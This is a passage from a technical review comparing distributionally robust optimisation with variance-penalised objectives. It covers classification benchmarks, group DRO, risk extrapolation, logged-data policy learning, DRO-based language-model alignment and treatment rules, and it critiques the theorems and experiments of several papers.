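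On the original data, the chi-square method again beat ERM, by 0.5 percentage points overall and 2.2 on the rare class. But an ordinary linear support vector machine reached 93.7% overall, and most differences between methods are smaller than their standard errors of 0.3 to 0.4 points. The improvement over ERM therefore replicates in direction, but the results give little reason to prefer the chi-square method to the alternatives.

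When the classes were more imbalanced, the chi-square method improved rare-class accuracy by 12 points over ERM, while focal loss and learned weights improved it by about 30. When labels were also reshuffled, the chi-square method did far worse than ERM. Mislabelled examples tend to have the largest losses, so optimising for the worst case over examples gives them the most weight. This may not be the whole explanation, because CVaR also concentrates on the largest losses and did slightly better than ERM.

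The most informative comparison adjusts the decision threshold. The experimenters lowered ERM's threshold from 0.5 to 0.26 so that its rare-class accuracy on validation data matched that of a strongly tilted model, and they adjusted the chi-square model in the same way. On test data, rare-class accuracy was almost equal, at 91.6% for ERM and 91.7% for the chi-square method, but the chi-square method had higher overall accuracy, at 92.4% compared with 91.7%. This difference of 0.7 points is several times the standard errors of 0.1 to 0.2, so the robust method improved overall accuracy in a way that moving ERM's threshold did not.

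That comparison is also the closest available substitute for plain class reweighting, which multiplies the loss of every rare example by a fixed factor. In a correctly specified logistic model, a threshold of 0.26 has the same effect as a factor of about 2.8, but the two can differ with 50,960 features and a limit on the coefficients. The protease experiment still lacks this obvious baseline, because the paper uses weights inversely proportional to class size only on a dataset of handwritten digits.

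### A direct penalty on other data

*Robust variance-regularized risk minimization with concomitant scaling* (Holland, 2023) comes closer to including a direct penalty as a control. The method targets the mean loss plus a multiple of its standard deviation, but replaces squared deviations with a function that grows more slowly, so that a few extreme losses have less influence. The resulting objective is not convex. Holland compared it with ERM, CVaR and the chi-square worst case by training linear classifiers on four datasets, two tabular and two of images.

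On three of the four datasets, the new method achieved a much lower mean plus standard deviation of the test loss than ERM, and did at least as well as the best CVaR and chi-square settings chosen after seeing the results. It did poorly on the fourth, a set of clothing images. This shows that direct minimisation can work without convexity. However, the score was the quantity the new method targets, so it doesn't measure which classifier makes fewer mistakes. In a smaller simulation with one outlier, the CVaR setting with the lowest error rate had the highest mean plus standard deviation.

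The comparison may also have disadvantaged the chi-square method. Holland minimised its dual form on batches of 32 examples, and the square root in that form biases the gradient. A cleaner control would use the ordinary standard deviation, match the radius and report both the expected loss and the error rate.

### Tabular comparisons from 2025 and 2026

*Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs* includes fixed example weights as a baseline, alongside uniform weights and several robust methods. Its experiments cover 14 tabular datasets with class imbalance, heavy-tailed targets or a shift between training and test data. ALSO, the adaptive method the paper proposes, did best on the most datasets. The choice of datasets favours robust methods, and the comparison does not include a variance penalty. In *Achieving First-Order Statistical Improvements in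 Data-Driven Optimization*, Lam and Wang cite a 2023 benchmark study by Wang and colleagues that found limited gains from DRO over ERM.

In *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, Kim, Jo and Chae (2026) reweighted whole groups of examples instead of single ones. They tuned a small part of TabPFN, a pretrained neural network that predicts labels for new rows of a table from a set of labelled rows. Each group in their evaluation combines a label with a binary attribute, and their main measure is accuracy on the worst group, averaged over five datasets. TabPFN reached 47.9% without tuning and 47.3% after tuning on the plain average loss.

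For the robust version, Kim and colleagues estimated groups by clustering the rows within each class, then minimised the highest average loss among these groups. Tuning the same small part of the network, they raised worst-group accuracy to 72.6%. Each cluster contains only one class, so the group weights can correct class imbalance directly. A chi-square ball over single examples has no such class-based groups, so this gain is not evidence for variance regularisation. On income data from three US states, worst-group accuracy rose less on average, from 66.8% to 71.1%, and in Massachusetts it fell from 77.0% to 70.9%.

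## Neural networks and shifts between groups

If each training example's group is known, a learner can penalise the variance of risk across groups instead of the variance of loss across single examples. A group's risk is the average loss on its examples. The groups might be the hospitals that supplied the data, or combinations of a label and some other attribute. Researchers usually call groups from separate sources domains or environments.

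For groups of equal size, the loss variance is the average variance within groups plus the variance between the group risks. Suppose a classifier has error rates of 10% and 30% in two equal groups. Its overall error rate is 20% and its loss variance is 0.16, of which 0.15 lies within the groups and 0.01 between them. A classifier with an error rate of 20% in both groups has the same loss variance, so an example-level penalty gives the two classifiers the same score, while a group-level penalty favours the second.

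### The algebra for a few groups

Let R₁, …, R_K be the risks of K groups, with mean R̄ and standard deviation s_R (dividing by K). The exact identity for the chi-square ball also holds with groups in place of examples. At η = K − 1 the ball contains every weighting of the groups, so the worst case is the largest group risk. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, train neural networks to minimise this largest risk, a method called group DRO. If the groups differ in size, even minimising R̄ differs from ERM, which weights each group by its number of examples.

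With two groups, s_R is half the difference between the risks, so R̄ + s_R is exactly the risk of the worse group. With more groups, let d be the distance from the mean up to the largest risk. The other K − 1 deviations sum to −d, so their squares sum to at least d²/(K − 1). Adding d² and dividing by K gives s_R² ≥ d²/(K − 1), and therefore

largest group risk ≤ R̄ + √(K − 1) · s_R.

The two sides are equal only if all the other groups tie. For three groups:

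| Group risks | R̄ | R̄ + √2 · s_R | Largest risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15, 0.15, 0.60 | 0.300 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 0.10, 0.20, 0.60 | 0.300 | 0.606 | 0.600 |
| 0.10, 0.60, 0.60 | 0.433 | 0.767 | 0.600 |

In the last row, the formula gives a value that is far too high because one group's risk is much lower than the others'. Raising that group's risk from 0.10 to 0.60 would lower the penalised objective from 0.767 to 0.600 without lowering any other group's risk.

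### Penalties that extrapolate

In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, Krueger and colleagues (2020) make use of this tendency to reward higher losses, which looked like a defect at the level of single examples. They assume that future domains may differ from one another in the same ways as the training domains, but by more. A model whose risk is nearly equal across the training domains should then lose less performance when the differences grow, even if equalising the risks means doing worse on the easiest domain.

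Their method V-REx minimises

Σ R_e + β · s_R²,

where β sets the strength of the penalty. This is a variance penalty, and because the first term is a sum, dividing by K shows that the coefficient relative to the mean risk is β/K. The gradient gives domain e a weight proportional to 1 + (2β/K)(R_e − R̄), which is negative when the domain's risk is more than K/(2β) below the mean. With two domains and β = 100, that distance is only 0.01.

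The minimax sibling, MM-REx, takes the largest weighted sum of the risks when the weights sum to 1 but may be negative down to a fixed limit. If no relative weight may fall below 1 − r, the objective is

R̄ + r · (largest risk − R̄).

For r up to 1, this is the penalty found earlier for a lower limit on relative weights. Setting r = 0 gives the plain mean of the risks, and r = 1 gives group DRO. When r is above 1, every domain except the worst gets a negative weight.

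Colored MNIST, an artificial dataset of handwritten digits, illustrates what the negative weights can achieve. The task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, with a quarter of the labels flipped at random, so a classifier that uses only shape has an error rate of at least 25%. Each digit is coloured red or green. Predicting from colour alone gives error rates of 20% and 10% in the two training domains, but 90% in the test domain, where the link between colour and label is reversed.

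The colour classifier has a mean error rate of 15% and a standard deviation of 5%, so its MM-REx score is 15% + 5% · r. The shape classifier scores 25% at every r. Group DRO corresponds to r = 1 and therefore selects colour. MM-REx selects shape only when r is above 2. The test domain is an exact weighted sum of the training domains, with weights of 8 and −7. No mixture with non-negative weights is close to it, since the colour classifier has an error rate of at most 20% in any such mixture.

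In Krueger and colleagues' experiment, V-REx reached 68.7% accuracy on the test domain and MM-REx 66.1%, compared with 22.3% for group DRO and 17.1% for ERM. A network trained on grey images, which can't use colour, reached 73.0%. The researchers obtained some of these results by tuning on the test set.

Equalising risks is harmful when labels are noisier in some domains than in others. No model can bring the risk in a noisy domain down to that in a clean one, so the penalty pushes the learner to do worse on the clean domain. Krueger and colleagues give a linear example in which one input causes the target and another is an effect of it. If only the noise in the target varies between domains, equalising the risks forces the coefficient on the cause to zero, so the model predicts only from the effect.

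### Whether the standard deviation matches the minimax version

V-REx and MM-REx penalise different measures of spread. Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020) try to connect them in *Risk Variance Penalization*. They replace the variance in V-REx with the standard deviation, which gives the objective R̄ + κ · s_R, and argue that this objective is equivalent to MM-REx.

The first step of their argument is sound. Take the chi-square ball over groups, but let the relative weights go down to 1 − r instead of 0. The Cauchy–Schwarz argument still applies, and the worst case equals R̄ + √η · s_R as long as

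η ≤ r² · s_R² / (R̄ − R_min)²,

where R_min is the smallest group risk. Allowing negative weights thus multiplies the usual exactness threshold by r².

MM-REx, however, has no chi-square limit. Xie and colleagues show that for any given model some coefficient κ makes the two objectives equal, and conclude that tuning one is equivalent to tuning the other. But the coefficient is

κ = r · (largest risk − R̄)/s_R,

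which depends on the model. With two domains the fraction is always 1, so κ = r for every model and the equivalence is exact. With three domains the fraction can be anything from 0.71 to 1.41.

This is enough to make the two objectives rank models differently, whatever their coefficients. Suppose model A has risks of 0.20, 0.20 and 0.50, and model B has risks of 0.45, 0.45 and 0. Both have a mean of 0.30. A has the smaller standard deviation, 0.141 compared with 0.212, so the standard-deviation penalty selects A for every κ above zero, as does V-REx for every positive β. B's largest risk is smaller than A's, 0.45 compared with 0.50, so MM-REx selects B for every r above zero.

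Xie and colleagues also prove that equality holds with high probability before anyone sees the data, but only for a smaller set of weights than MM-REx allows, because the theorem adds a chi-square limit. With three domains, the theorem's stated probability can't exceed about 9%, and reaching 95% would take at least 96 domains. The corresponding theorem for a whole class of models also covers only the smaller set of weights.

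They suggest setting κ = 1.96/√K, which is 1.13 for three training domains. They treat the training domains as random draws from a population of domains, so the penalised objective should be an upper confidence bound on the average risk in that population. The nominal confidence level is 97.5%, but it relies on a normal approximation to the average of only three domain risks, however many examples each domain supplies. If the domain risks are themselves normally distributed, the actual level for a fixed model is about 87.5%.

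### Error rates give the same ranking as ERM

The choice between a penalty and a worst case makes no difference if both lead to the model that ERM gives. As noted earlier, minimising the worst case leads to that model for 0/1 losses when single examples can be reweighted freely. In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) prove for φ-divergences in general that the worst-case error rate rises strictly with the ordinary error rate until the worst-case rate reaches 1. A learner who chooses settings by their worst-case error rate on validation data will therefore choose those with the lowest ordinary error rate, or find that all the candidates tie at 1.

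The standard-deviation penalty gives the same ranking up to that point, but beyond it the penalty can rank the classifier with more errors first, as in the earlier comparison of losses (0, 1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1, 1, 1).

Training normally uses a smoother loss, such as logistic loss, for which robust training and ERM can give different models. Hu and colleagues show that any stationary point of robust training is also a stationary point of ERM with some steeper loss, which grows faster on badly misclassified examples. Under mild conditions, minimising the steeper loss is still a way to seek the lowest error rate on the training distribution. This fits the lower error rates in the protease experiment.

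The theorem doesn't extend to known groups. The classifier with group error rates of 10% and 30% ties with the one at 20% and 20% when the adversary can reweight single examples freely, but group DRO selects the second. Restricting the adversary to whole groups therefore favours the classifier with the lower worst-group error, which reweighting single examples can't do at any radius when the loss is 0/1.

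### Networks that fit every training example

A large neural network can often reduce the loss on every training example to nearly zero. Every weighted average of the losses is then nearly zero, as is their variance across examples and across groups. The same network can therefore minimise ERM's objective, the worst-case loss and the variance-penalised objective.

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) shows that, in simple cases, reweighting the training examples doesn't change which model is learned, even though many models may fit the data equally well. One such case is a linear model with more parameters than examples, linearly independent inputs and squared loss. Each gradient step adds some combination of the training inputs to the parameters, whatever the example weights are. From a given starting point, only one set of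 parameters reachable in this way fits every example, so any reweighting method that drives the training loss to zero reaches the same model as ERM.

The argument doesn't need the weights to be positive, so it also covers a variance penalty if training reaches zero loss. Zhai and colleagues extend their result to sufficiently wide neural networks if the weights converge to positive values and the steps are small. With logistic loss, the parameters of a linear model grow without limit, but under similar conditions their direction is the same as for ERM.

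Learners can avoid this outcome by stopping training early or adding a strong ℓ2 penalty, which penalises the squared size of the parameters. Sagawa and colleagues tried both on three datasets in which an irrelevant attribute usually predicts the label. Waterbirds consists of photographs of water and land birds pasted onto matching or mismatched backgrounds, and its smallest group has 56 of the 4,795 training images. In CelebA, the task is to identify hair colour in photographs of celebrities, and blond men are rare. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another, and negation words are misleading clues. The table gives test accuracy on the worst group.

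| | Waterbirds: ERM / group DRO | CelebA: ERM / group DRO | MultiNLI: ERM / group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training to convergence | 60.0% / 76.9% | 41.1% / 41.1% | 65.7% / 66.4% |
| Strong ℓ2 penalty | 21.3% / 84.6% | 37.8% / 86.7% | – |
| Early stopping | 6.7% / 86.0% | 25.0% / 88.3% | 66.0% / 77.7% |

Under standard training, the two methods perform almost equally well on CelebA and MultiNLI, as the theory predicts. The paper's text reports no improvement from group DRO in this setting, although its table shows a gain of 17 points on Waterbirds.

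When a network can't fit every example, the objective determines which ones it fits poorly. With a strong ℓ2 penalty on Waterbirds, ERM's accuracy on its worst training group was 35.7%, compared with 97.5% for group DRO. Comparing the methods under the same regularisation exaggerates the benefit of group DRO, because regularisation lowered ERM's worst-group accuracy. When each method uses its best setting, group DRO's worst-group accuracy is higher by 26 points on Waterbirds, 47 on CelebA and 12 on MultiNLI. With early stopping, group DRO's average accuracy was 0.6 to 2.8 points below ERM's.

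For wide networks with squared loss, Zhai and colleagues quantify this requirement. If a regularised network still reaches a training loss below ε, its predictions differ from those of unregularised ERM by at most the order of √ε. Reweighting therefore has little effect unless the regulariser is strong enough to worsen the fit to the training data. Their theorems assume training continues indefinitely, so they don't contradict the gains from early stopping.

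Even with strong regularisation, the smallest Waterbirds group had a gap of 15.4 points between training and test accuracy, compared with 1.0 for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add C/√n_g to the training loss of each group, where n_g is the number of examples in the group and C is a tuning constant, before taking the maximum over groups. The added term corrects for sampling error within each group, while the maximum protects against changes in the groups' proportions.

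### Benchmarks with unseen domains

In these three datasets, the test groups also appear in the training data, so group DRO protects against exactly the change that the evaluation measures. Domain generalisation is harder because the test domain is absent from the training data.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, introduced DomainBed to compare methods for this problem under identical conditions. They trained 45,900 networks on seven image datasets, holding out one domain at a time, and drew 20 random hyperparameter settings for each method and test domain. No method beat ERM's average accuracy by more than one point under any rule for choosing among the settings. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) says DomainBed revealed that earlier reported gains came largely from inconsistent evaluation.

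| Accuracy on held-out domains | ERM | Group DRO | V-REx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven datasets, settings chosen on the training domains | 67.0% | 65.5% | – |
| Seven datasets, settings chosen by leaving out one training domain at a time | 63.8% | 61.8% | – |
| Seven datasets, settings chosen on the test domain | 68.9% | 68.4% | – |
| PACS, 2021 DomainBed figures | 85.5% | 84.4% | 84.9% |
| VLCS, 2021 DomainBed figures | 77.5% | 76.7% | 78.3% |
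| OfficeHome, 2026 runs without tuning | 65.8% | – | 57.6% |
| TerraIncognita, 2026 runs without tuning | 46.2% | – | 40.5% |

About three quarters of group DRO's deficit in the first row comes from one dataset, DomainNet, where it scored 33.7%, compared with 41.2% for ERM. On PACS, whose domains are photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the standard errors for single held-out domains are mostly between half a point and two points, so the small differences there and on VLCS don't establish a ranking.

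Recent papers often reprint those baselines, so matching figures in them do not count as replication. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) and *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) give the same figures for both datasets, and *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* (2026) gives them for PACS.

The last two rows come from new training runs by Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization*. They averaged results over a default setting and two random ones, drawing the random V-REx penalty weights from between 0.1 and 100,000. V-REx scored 8.2 points below ERM on OfficeHome, a dataset of everyday objects. When Krueger and colleagues tuned V-REx in DomainBed, it was only 0.8 points behind on the same dataset. Badly chosen settings therefore probably caused most of the larger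 deficit, and they are a real problem for anyone without a good way of choosing them.

The usual practice of choosing settings by validation accuracy can also cancel the penalty. On Colored MNIST, a classifier that relies on colour does best on validation data from the two training domains described earlier, so this practice rules out the settings that suppress colour. With this selection rule, V-REx scored 52.1% on the dataset in DomainBed, which averages over three choices of test domain, and ERM scored 52.0%. Invariant risk minimisation, a related method that looks for features on which the same classifier is optimal in every domain, scored 51.8%. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz selected settings on the test domain instead, invariant risk minimisation reached 70.2% and ERM 58.5%. They conclude that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete.

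### What separate tuning hides

These benchmarks are weak evidence on whether a variance penalty is a good surrogate for a worst case. Each method gets its own search over learning rates, regularisation and penalty weights, so the benchmarks compare whole training procedures. Two methods can therefore reach the same accuracy despite very different objectives, and a difference in accuracy can come from luck in the search. V-REx and group DRO also have different radii. Group DRO allows every mixture of the training domains, while the radius of V-REx depends on β and on how much the model's risks differ across those domains.

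Xie and colleagues came closer to a controlled comparison by fixing the coefficient at 1.13 and otherwise using DomainBed's standard settings. With three training domains, the objective with the standard-deviation penalty equals group DRO's at a coefficient between 0.71 and 1.41, depending on how the risks vary across domains, so 1.13 is a reasonable match. They measured accuracy on the worst of the four domains and reported the best value reached during training. Averaged over held-out domains, the results on PACS were 87.0% for the penalty, 86.7% for group DRO and 86.2% for ERM. On VLCS they were 73.1%, 72.6% and 72.9%, respectively.

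The penalty and group DRO gave similar results, as the algebra would suggest, but ERM's results were almost as close to both. The standard deviations across repetitions were mostly between one and three points, so the experiment can't show whether the penalty is a good surrogate for group DRO or whether both methods just behave like ERM. The coefficient had more effect when it was large. At 100, accuracy on PACS fell to 83.5% with the standard-deviation penalty and to 84.3% with V-REx.

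A direct test would be to train a network with one objective and record the group risks at each checkpoint. With three domains, the three risks are enough to compute the penalised objective, the worst case at the matching radius and the exactness condition. Training a second network with the other objective, from the same starting point and with the same settings, would show whether any gap in the objectives leads to different predictions.

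## Policies learned from logged data and human preferences

In supervised learning, the correct label lets a learner compute the loss of any prediction. A log of past decisions records only the outcomes of the decisions that were made. If a website showed a visitor one advert, we can't tell from the log whether the visitor would have clicked on another.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. To estimate a new policy's average loss from an old policy's log, the learner multiplies each recorded loss by an importance weight, which is the new policy's probability of the logged action divided by the old policy's. The weighted average has the correct expectation as long as the old policy sometimes takes every action the new one would take, but its variance can be very high.

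Suppose a log covers 10,000 visits, and the old policy showed advert A at random 98% of the time and advert B 2% of the time. A click has a loss of −1 and no click has a loss of 0. The true click rates are 5% for A and 4% for B. The estimate for the policy "always B" gives a weight of 50 to each of the roughly 200 visits where the old policy showed B and zero to the rest, so it depends on about eight clicks. Its standard error is 1.4 percentage points, compared with 0.22 for "always A". The variances differ by a factor of about 41, whereas in ordinary classification, models with error rates of 4% and 5% have similar loss variances.

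ERM picks the worse advert in about 23% of such logs. A penalty of two standard errors reduces this to about 0.2%. But if B's true click rate is 6%, ERM misses the better advert about 30% of the time, and the penalised rule misses it about 93% of the time. The penalty strongly favours policies that resemble the one that produced the log.

### Counterfactual risk minimisation

Swaminathan and Joachims proposed this penalty for logged data in 2015. Their algorithm, POEM, chooses among policies that make an action's probability proportional to the exponential of a linear score. *Distributionally Robust Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (Faury, Tanielian and colleagues, 2019) restates POEM's objective as minimising m + λ√(V/n), where m and V are the mean and variance of the weighted costs. The second term is Maurer and Pontil's standard-deviation penalty, with η = λ²/n. Faury and colleagues credit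 POEM with the best results of its time on a collection of tasks with logged data.

POEM also clips the importance weights at a maximum M, which reduces the variance but adds bias. With M = 10, the average estimate of B's click rate falls from 4% to 0.8%. Clipping understates the benefit of rare actions when losses are negative, as they are here, and understates their harm when losses are positive.

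The variance penalty can't correct every failure of these estimates. If all costs are positive, a flexible policy can avoid every logged action, which makes every importance weight zero. Its estimated cost and the variance are then both zero, the lowest possible values. A self-normalised estimator, which divides by the average importance weight, addresses this problem.

### The robust version

Faury and colleagues replaced the penalised objective with the largest expected cost over a neighbourhood of the logged data's empirical distribution. They show that when this neighbourhood is a chi-square ball with a "small enough" radius, the largest expected cost equals the mean plus √η standard deviations, which makes POEM a special case of DRO. *Evaluating and Learning Robust Bandit Policies Under Uncertain Causal Mechanisms* (2025) repeats the equivalence without mentioning the radius.

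The exactness condition matters more here than in most supervised problems because coding rewards as negative losses creates a long lower tail, with the smallest loss far below the mean. If "always B" has k recorded clicks, its exactness threshold is k/(n − k), or 0.0008 for eight clicks. The threshold for "always A" is about 0.05. A penalty of j standard errors is therefore exact only if the policy has about j² clicks or more.

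With three clicks, B's estimated rate is 1.5%, and subtracting two standard errors gives −0.23%. A policy with no recorded clicks scores 0, so the penalty ranks it above B. With non-negative weights, the worst-case click rate is 0 for both. In the example this happens in only about 4% of logs, but a learner searching thousands of policies will evaluate many with little support in the data.

The robust objective also loses its usual computational advantage, because the losses of POEM's policies are not generally convex in their parameters.

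Faury and colleagues then tried a Kullback–Leibler neighbourhood. Their expansion for smooth divergences omits φ″(1), so the penalty it gives for KL is too small by a factor of √2. Their algorithm, KL-CRM, uses exponential tilting. It minimises the expected loss under weights proportional to exp(ℓᵢ/γ), where γ is a tuning constant. Because γ is the same for every policy, the objective, approximately m + s²/γ, penalises the variance instead of the standard deviation.

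It can also make an improvement raise the objective. If the gradient includes the change in the weights, this happens when the loss being lowered is already more than γ below the weighted mean. The clicks on B have losses of −50, so it would happen to them at any γ below about 50.

KL-CRM outperformed the existing methods on four public datasets. Since the chi-square version coincides with POEM at small radii, this result favours the KL neighbourhood over the chi-square one, but it doesn't show whether a robust objective is better than the variance penalty it replaces.

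### Aligning a language model

Developers also train language models as policies, with prompts as the situations and responses as the actions. A reward model, usually fitted to human choices between responses, supplies the scores. In *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, Sahu and Wells add robustness to an existing method called REBEL. In each round, REBEL draws two responses to each prompt from the current model and minimises the squared error

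[(1/h) · (change in log-probability of response 1 − change for response 2) − (reward 1 − reward 2)]²,

where h is a step size. The model thus learns to favour one response over the other in proportion to the difference in reward.

The robust version, DRO-REBEL, minimises the worst-case average of this loss over a Wasserstein, KL or chi-square neighbourhood. The relevant variance is how much the squared errors vary across response pairs. Some other alignment methods penalise a different quantity, the disagreement among several reward models about the same response.

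In the April 2026 version, Sahu and Wells prove that the chi-square objective equals m + √η · s if essentially every loss is at least m − s/√η. This is the exactness condition rearranged, so the earlier objection to an unconditional statement doesn't apply to this version. The condition is plausible for squared errors, since it holds for η up to about 2 when the errors are normal.

Their chi-square theorem bounds the squared distance between the learned parameters and those that minimise the population's robust objective. The bound is of order √(d/n), up to logarithms, for d parameters and n pairs per round. For KL and Wasserstein neighbourhoods they prove the faster rate d/n, which they conjecture also holds for chi-square. These results show how closely the learner approximates the robust solution, but not whether that solution earns a higher reward than ordinary REBEL's.

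The theorem's statement omits the exactness condition, but its proof assumes it. The proof also applies the identity to the sample, where the identity can fail even if it holds in the population. It also requires the loss variance to stay above a fixed level. The analysis also assumes that the responses' features vary in every direction under every distribution in the ball. At η = 1 the ball includes any half of the population, so this assumption fails if some feature is the same for both responses in half of the pairs.

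A separate problem is that the training formula, which is the dual form given earlier, is printed with the factor √(2ρ) instead of √(1 + 2ρ). When ρ is below ½, the printed expression keeps falling as the cut-off c decreases, so it has no minimum. The implementation, which searches a finite list of candidates, would then return the lowest candidate for every such ρ. When ρ is above ½, the effective radius is η = 2ρ − 1 instead of 2ρ.

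### What the alignment experiments measure

Sahu and Wells trained two Llama models on one set of prompts and tested them on pairs of responses to a different set. People had chosen the better response in each pair. The table gives the share of test pairs for which training increased the model's preference for the chosen response.

| Method | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
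| REBEL | 73.8% | 75.0% |
| Wasserstein version | 76.1% | 76.9% |
| KL version | 76.4% | 77.3% |
| Chi-square version | 77.3% | 78.0% |

The chi-square version beat REBEL by 3.5 and 3.0 points, and beat the KL version by less than one point. The published margins of error are between 1.1 and 1.5 points, roughly the sampling error for a test set of 1,000 pairs. The results are therefore some evidence for robust training, but not for preferring chi-square to KL. The measure also uses existing responses, so it doesn't show whether the model writes better ones.

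In a smaller experiment, GPT-2 was trained with a reward that gave 10% weight to anger and 90% to fear, and the mix was then varied at test time. REBEL's reward fell as the mix moved away from the training value, while the chi-square version was the most stable. The worst-case objective can't explain this stability, because the chi-square ball around the training sample doesn't include this shift. Changing the mix changes the reward difference for a given pair of responses, whereas reweighting the sample can only change how often that pair appears.

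The paper cites χPO, a 2024 method by Audrey Huang and others, as evidence for chi-square robustness, but χPO uses the chi-square divergence to keep the trained model close to a reference model. That divergence equals the variance of the importance weights when the reference model supplies the data. In the advert example it is 49 for "always B" and 0.02 for "always A", regardless of who clicks. Penalising the divergence discourages policies that can't be evaluated well from the log, but it involves neither the variance of the losses nor a worst case over examples.

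### Treatment rules from observational data

Mandal (2026) studies how to learn rules for deciding whom to treat from records of past treatments and outcomes, in *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data*. A rule's advantage is the average of (2π(x) − 1)τ(x), where π(x) is the probability of treating a person with characteristics x and τ(x) is the expected effect of treatment. The robust learner maximises the lowest advantage across populations with a different mix of people. Because τ is unknown, Mandal estimates it with doubly robust scores, which combine a model of outcomes with a model of who received treatment and remain reliable if either model is accurate.

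One theorem bounds the shortfall in worst-case advantage by order √(d/n), up to logarithms, plus the error from the scores. Its chi-square version doesn't need the closed form. If few people have effects close to zero, a second theorem gives a rate between 1/√n and 1/n. Its method fits the dual variables and chooses the rule on separate parts of the data, to avoid the robust objective's bias in small samples. For chi-square, the proof of this second theorem replaces the worst case with m − √(2ρ) · s, where η = 2ρ. The lemma for this step omits the non-negativity condition, which for rewards is that η must not exceed s² divided by the squared distance from the mean to the largest reward.

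Without that condition, a policy can score higher under the formula by withholding treatment from the people who would benefit most. Suppose the effect is 0.1 for 99% of people and 1 for the other 1%, with outcomes in an interval of width M = 1. The second theorem allows ρ up to σ₀/(4√2 M), where σ₀² is a lower bound on the variance of |τ|. This gives η ≈ 0.032 here, which is above the exactness threshold of 0.010 for treating everyone.

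| Rule | Closed form | True worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 0.093 | 0.1 |
| Treat the 1% with probability 0.55 and everyone else always | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The formula prefers the second rule only because it makes the advantage equal for everyone. This contradicts an inequality that the proof needs.

The error comes from the radius limit. The supporting lemma contains √(2ρ), but the theorem's proof uses √2 · ρ. Restoring the square root changes the limit to η ≤ σ₀²/(16M²), or 0.0005 in the example. At that radius, the closed form is exact in the population for every rule that treats each person with probability 0 or 1, and for all rules close enough to the best one. The missing condition then follows from the theorem's other assumptions, so the correction appears to repair the argument, but only for much smaller radii.

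At such radii, robustness hardly affects which rule is chosen. For a rule without randomisation, (2π − 1)² is 1, so all such rules have the same mean squared advantage. Among those with a positive mean, a higher mean therefore implies a lower variance, and the penalised objective gives the same ranking as the ordinary average. The theorem also assumes that the class includes the rule that treats exactly those who benefit. That rule is best for each person, so it is best for every mix of people and at every radius. The fast rate therefore describes convergence to a rule that is also the target of ordinary policy learning.

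Mandal's experiment simulates a Californian welfare-to-work programme, with three counties for training and three for testing. It uses ρ = 0.4 for KL and chi-square, but the chi-square theorem never applies above about 0.09 as printed, or 0.008 after the correction. The CVaR version clearly outperformed ERM in the training counties and in test counties such as Alameda and Butte. However, in the simulation, education's influence on the treatment effect has opposite signs in the training and test counties. As in the GPT-2 experiment, the outcome for a given input changes, so the gain in the test counties isn't evidence that the method protects against the shifts covered by the theory.

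## Choosing the penalty or the radius

Both objectives have a parameter to set, which papers express as a radius, a variance coefficient or a divergence penalty. These can all lead to the same trained model, so comparing rules for choosing them first requires converting between them.

### Converting one parameter into another

Write c for the coefficient in the variance-penalised objective m(θ) + c · s(θ)². At a smooth minimum with s > 0, the gradient is zero:

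∇m + 2cs · ∇s = 0.

For the standard-deviation penalty, the same condition is

∇m + √η · ∇s = 0.

The two agree at a model where 2cs = √η, so

c = √η/(2s), or equivalently η = 4c²s².

For the soft chi-square penalty, c = 1/(4λ), so the matching value of λ is s/(2√η). For another smooth divergence with soft parameter δ, the matching value is δ ≈ φ″(1) · √η/s when δ is small.

Suppose a learner trains on n = 2,500 examples with c = 0.1, and the fitted model's losses have a standard deviation of s = 0.4. Then √η = 2 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.08, so η = 0.0064 = 16/n, which corresponds to a penalty of four standard errors. If the learner then adds useful features and s falls to 0.1, the same c corresponds to η = 0.0004, or a penalty of one standard error. Keeping the penalty at four standard errors would require c = 0.4.

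A fixed coefficient doesn't correspond to a fixed radius, even within a single training run, because s changes as the model improves. The conversion holds only at the solution where s was measured.

It is more reliable in one direction than in the other. Let θ* minimise the standard-deviation penalty, let s* be its standard deviation, and set c = √η/(2s*). For any other model, s² ≥ 2s*s − s*², so

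m + cs² ≥ m + √η · s − √η · s*/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at θ*, where the two sides are equal, so θ* also minimises the variance penalty. This argument does not require convexity.

The converse can fail. Suppose model A has a loss of 1.8 on every example, while model B has losses of 0 and 2 equally often. With c = 0.5, the variance penalty gives 1.8 for A and 1.5 for B, so it selects B. The matching radius at B is η = 1. With this radius, the standard-deviation penalty gives 1.8 for A and 2 for B, so it selects A. With convex losses, this can't happen if the exactness condition holds strictly at the variance penalty's minimiser, because the robust objective is convex.

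### A confidence level for one model

The simplest statistical rule is to set the radius so that the robust objective is an upper confidence bound on a model's expected loss. In large samples, a fixed model's average loss falls more than 1.645 standard errors below its expected loss about 5% of the time. A one-sided 95% bound therefore needs √(nη) = 1.645, or η = 2.71/n.

Empirical likelihood, a method that Art Owen introduced in 1988, reaches the same number by reweighting the data. Take a candidate value μ for the expected loss and find how far the weights must move before the weighted average equals μ. For the chi-square divergence, the exact identity gives the smallest sufficient radius as

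η = (μ − m)²/s²,

provided no weight has to be cut off at zero. Multiplying by n gives the square of the distance from m to μ in standard errors. When μ is the true expected loss, this is approximately the square of a standard normal variable, which has a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. The values of μ that need at most nη = 3.84 form a two-sided 95% interval. For an upper bound alone, the whole 5% can go into one tail, which gives 2.71.

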